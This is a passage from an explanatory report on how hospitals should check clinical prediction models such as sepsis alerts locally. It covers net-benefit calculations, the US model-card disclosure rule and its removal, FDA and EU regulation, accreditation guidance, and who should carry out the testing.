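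The first result is equivalent to finding about eight cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. The second is about zero, so the hospital would do as well without the model. With the vendor's outcome rate of 7%, the same sheet gives 0.041 at p = 10%, which would be clearly worthwhile. Whether the model is worth buying can therefore depend on a hospital's outcome rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

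Net benefit is zero when p equals the PPV, so the break-even point here is 9.8%. A model is better than no model only if its PPV is higher than the risk at which clinicians would act.

The hospital also has to compare the alert with alternatives, such as treating every patient as if the alert had fired. With a 2% outcome rate and p = 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.02 − 0.98 × 1/19, or −0.032, which is much worse than using the model. The hospital's current screening method is harder to beat, because it may catch many of the same patients for less money.

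The net benefit calculation treats every true alert as helpful, which is often wrong. If half of the 16 true alerts come after a doctor has already ordered treatment, only eight can help. At p = 5%, the net benefit then falls from 0.0083 to 0.0003, so the model offers almost no benefit. The analyst should therefore count a true alert as a benefit only if it arrives in time to change care.

The choice of p is a clinical judgement on which clinicians will differ, so van der Meijden and colleagues calculated net benefit at every p from 0% to 30%. Overall, the localised versions of PERISCOPE had a higher net benefit than the original version, and than treating everyone or no one, over a wide range of these values. At Leiden, however, the model had no advantage over either policy for emergency operations or for patients who already had an infection. A hospital with such results could use the model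 for planned surgery but not for these two groups.

The result also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues found a higher standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by the outcome rate) under the Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 definitions of sepsis than under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

### Refusing a model or switching it off

A hospital has good reason to refuse a model whose net benefit is no higher than that of current practice, even at the best available threshold and after any adjustment the hospital can make. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for hospitals, assigns this decision to the hospital even when the vendor supplies the documentation and updates.

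Hospitals seldom publish their decisions to reject a model. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports one such decision at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Its committee requires every model to be tested on UW Health's own live data before approval. By 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment", a tool that performed too poorly to enter clinical use. The paper does not name the tool or give its results, so other hospitals considering the same product could not learn from the test.

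A hospital may stop using a model because it no longer needs the prediction. For example, one model predicted which days an emergency department would be busy enough to call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the model. Poor performance after launch is another reason to stop. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

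A hospital's decision to reject a model applies only to that version at that time. A hospital that rejected Epic's first sepsis model would have had good reason to test the second, which ranked patients better than the first at all four health systems that compared them.

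## What vendors must disclose and what hospitals must check

A hospital can compare its own result with the vendor's figure only if the vendor explains how it got that figure. In the United States, a federal rule has required vendors of certified record systems to disclose some of this since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. No federal rule makes a US hospital measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before switching it on. European law puts more duties on vendors and hospitals, but most of them do not apply yet.

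### The US disclosure rule and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the programme that certifies EHR software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% had it in 2021, according to ONC's figures in the Federal Register. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every hospital.

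In January 2024 ONC issued a rule called HTI-1, which contained what The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems. A vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to show users 31 "source attributes", together known as a model card. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. It covered who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it was meant for, its known risks and the data it learned from. These were the main items on validation:

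| Item | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|
| Outside data | The source or clinical setting of any test on data other than the development data |
| Tester | Who carried out the outside test |
| Patients | How representative the patients in that test were |
| Method | How the tester carried out the validation |
| Results | Validity and fairness in the development source, in outside data and in local data |
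| Upkeep | How often the vendor monitors and updates the model |

HTI-1 did not require an outside test, and a vendor that had none could mark the items about it as unavailable. The rule also did not prescribe a performance measure, a unit of analysis or an outcome definition. A vendor could have reported an AUROC of 0.83 without saying whether it was calculated per patient or per prediction, and still have complied fully.

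In December 2025 ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, to reduce the burden of certification. The proposal was to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, with one revision dropping the model card entirely (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still dropped the model card. Vendors also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

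The US Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Hospitals can still consult the cards until then, and it would be sensible to save a copy of the card for each model they use.

### The argument over the model card

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC also argued in its proposal that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved care, for instance by leading hospitals to test a model on local data.

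That last argument is weak, because the requirement was less than a year old when ONC made the argument. A local test can take a year of data, and hospitals seldom publish the results. The first reason is probably true but only partly relevant. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the card's actual readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. A description of the validation data is useful to the committee deciding whether to install the model, even though a night nurse has no use for it.

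The third reason depends on how much the other two bodies of law cover. Since May 2025, the nondiscrimination rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A model that is equally inaccurate for everyone could satisfy this rule. The FDA's rules cover accuracy, but only for software that counts as a medical device.

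After 28 December, a US hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests requiring the 31 attributes at purchase and with every update. The hospital should add what HTI-1 left out: the unit of analysis, the outcome definition with its onset time, the exclusions, and the AUROC at each test site. It also needs the right to publish its own results and to export every score with its time and model version. Without the export, it may be unable to run a local test.

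### Which software the FDA treats as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the background to the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices or patterns such as a heart tracing.
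2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its recommendation independently, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance it revised in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift.

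The important change for hospital alerts is that the FDA has removed most of the 2022 wording that excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, though the National Law Review notes that the wording survives in at least one place. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that urgent alerts can still count as devices, although some readers concluded otherwise, because the guidance's examples of devices still include urgent software, such as a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog's summary of the guidance, also lists software that detects sepsis from real-time data as a device, and says that risk calculators for long-term outcomes can be exempt.

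On this reading, a sepsis or deterioration alert is a device. A score for readmission within 30 days is harder to classify, because it is neither urgent nor long-term. Practice does not always follow the guidance closely, and Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. A hospital should ask the vendor in writing whether the FDA has authorised the model and, if not, why the vendor considers it exempt.

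A vendor that claims the exemption must meet the fourth criterion. According to DocNotes, this requires the vendor to give clinicians the model's inputs and data sources, an account of how it developed and validated the model, and the model's known limitations. These disclosures overlap with the model card, so a vendor that refuses to supply this information undermines its own claim to be exempt. The criterion is also hard to meet for a model with dozens of inputs and a secret formula, because a nurse who sees a score of 41 cannot work out how the model calculated it.

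If the model counts as a medical device, the vendor has to give the FDA evidence that it works. In 2021 the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published principles of good machine learning practice, which call for developers to keep test data independent of training data and list the site among the possible sources of dependence. The principles set no minimum number of outside hospitals for testing. On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew a separate guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports. FDA authorisation therefore gives a buyer some assurance about the vendor's tests, but it is not a local validation.

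### Duties in the European Union

Two sets of EU rules apply. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence once hospitals are using the product.

The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. This includes most models that score patients for sepsis or deterioration. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the vendor, from the deployer, here the hospital.

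| | Provider (vendor) | Deployer (hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use development and test data that suit the intended patients and setting | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose |
| Performance | State the accuracy, how it was measured, and circumstances that could change it | Follow the instructions for use |
| People | Design the system so that staff can oversee it | Assign oversight to trained and competent staff |
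| After launch | Run a monitoring system and correct faults | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

None of the duties in the hospital's column explicitly requires it to calculate an AUROC or a PPV before the alert goes live. The closest is the duty on input data. A hospital would probably breach that duty if its creatinine results reached the model in the wrong unit, and it would need some kind of local check to discover the error.

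A hospital that localises a model can take on the vendor's legal duties. Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Retraining could count as such a modification unless the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. Before retraining a model, a European hospital should ask the vendor whether that assessment covers the change and get the answer in writing.

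The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by name and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Most hospital prediction models are in the later group. Emergency patient triage systems are among the uses listed by name, so a vendor of a score that ranks patients on arrival should plan for the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation already applies to both kinds of model.

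### Guidance from the Joint Commission

In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the two aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of US health care organisations. They issued their first guidance that September.

CHAI says its guidance with the Joint Commission asks hospitals to set policies for "appropriate local validation" and for monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that, before buying a model, a hospital should ask how the vendor validated it, how the vendor looked for bias and whether the vendor can validate it locally. The hospital should then name the people responsible for monitoring the model and test it regularly. It can build its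 own monitoring system or pay an outside company, including its EHR vendor, to do the work.

Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the guidance as voluntary. The press release quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Why the Joint Commission/CHAI Collaboration Around AI Makes Perfect Sense* leaves local validation "to be flexibly interpreted", so a hospital could run the model in silent mode for a year with chart review, or it could just read the vendor's report. The Joint Commission has since added a certification in the responsible use of AI, but a hospital can keep its ordinary accreditation without it, because the certification is also voluntary (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*).

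*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists requesting model cards from vendors alongside testing on local data. From 28 December, US vendors of certified software will be able to refuse such a request unless a contract requires them to comply.

### How many hospitals test their models

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (*Health Affairs*, 2025), Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. They found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models on their own data for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias.

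Hospitals were more likely to test if they developed models of their own, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins. Independent hospitals that had little money to spare and bought all their models were less likely to test, although they depend most on the vendor's figure because they have nobody who has built a model and knows how one can fail.

A newer ONC brief on the association's 2024 survey gives higher figures: 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The rise from 61% to 82% may reflect better practice, but it isn't a reliable measure of improvement because the two analyses may have counted hospitals differently. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated" could mean a full validation or a quick look at a few dozen charts. Neither survey shows how many of the evaluations could have detected a model that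 performed as poorly as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan.

### Who should do the testing

Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace the usual external validation, because a good result at one hospital does not establish that a model will work at another. Epic's first model performed unevenly even within a single hospital network, which supports their argument. An outside tester using clean research data would also have missed the image-format fault in Toronto. Only the hospital can check its own mapping, data feed and staff response.

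The main objection is that many hospitals cannot do this work. A small hospital may have no statistician and may need more than a decade to collect enough cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. Separate tests also duplicate effort. If each test took 200 hours of staff time, the 731 hospitals using Epic's second model in August 2025 would use about 146,000 hours in total.

**Shared laboratories.** Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories in *JAMA* in 2024. A laboratory would test a model on records from several health systems and publish a report that any buyer could use. It could employ specialists whom a small hospital could not afford, apply the same outcome definition at every site and measure how much performance varies between them. It would also be more independent than the vendor, as long as its income did not depend on vendors who could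 take their business elsewhere.

But a laboratory would get its data from hospitals with good records and the staff to share them, probably mostly large academic centres. Their patients differ from those of a 25-bed rural hospital, where sepsis may be rarer and a larger share of the alerts may be false, as was the case at Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals.

A vendor already has the formula, the engineers and a connection to its customers' systems, so it could run the same test at hundreds of hospitals at little extra cost. It could also warn all of them when a fault appears at one. But the vendor has an interest in the result, and it chooses the outcome definition and the unit of analysis, both of which can raise the AUROC without any dishonesty. Even Epic, the market leader, says it advises customers to validate locally, so it does not offer its own figure as a substitute.

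These proposals can mostly be combined, because a local check consists of several tasks. The vendor can supply the code and the fictitious test patients, and a laboratory can estimate the model's average performance and how much performance varies between hospitals. The hospital still has to confirm that its inputs are correct, review charts and decide how many false alerts its staff can handle.

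Small hospitals benefit most from combining the results. Suppose a laboratory finds an average AUROC of 0.80 across many hospitals, with a standard deviation between them (τ) of 0.05. A small hospital with 25 sepsis cases measures 0.70, with a standard error (SE) of 0.06. If the hospital resembles those in the laboratory's test, the best estimate weights each figure by its precision:

combined AUROC = (0.80 ÷ τ² + 0.70 ÷ SE²) ÷ (1 ÷ τ² + 1 ÷ SE²) = 0.76

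| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Local test only | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others. The local result lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.76, so 25 cases are worth analysing even though they are too few to answer the question on their own. But if the hospital is unlike those in the laboratory's test, the calculation will pull its estimate towards an average that doesn't apply to it.

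Some of the most useful local checks need no cases. A hospital can compare its inputs with the vendor's averages, run the vendor's test patients through the model, and count alerts while the model runs in silent mode. An analyst at a neighbouring hospital could help with all three. In Toronto, reading the first week's output would have shown that the model was flagging every kidney.
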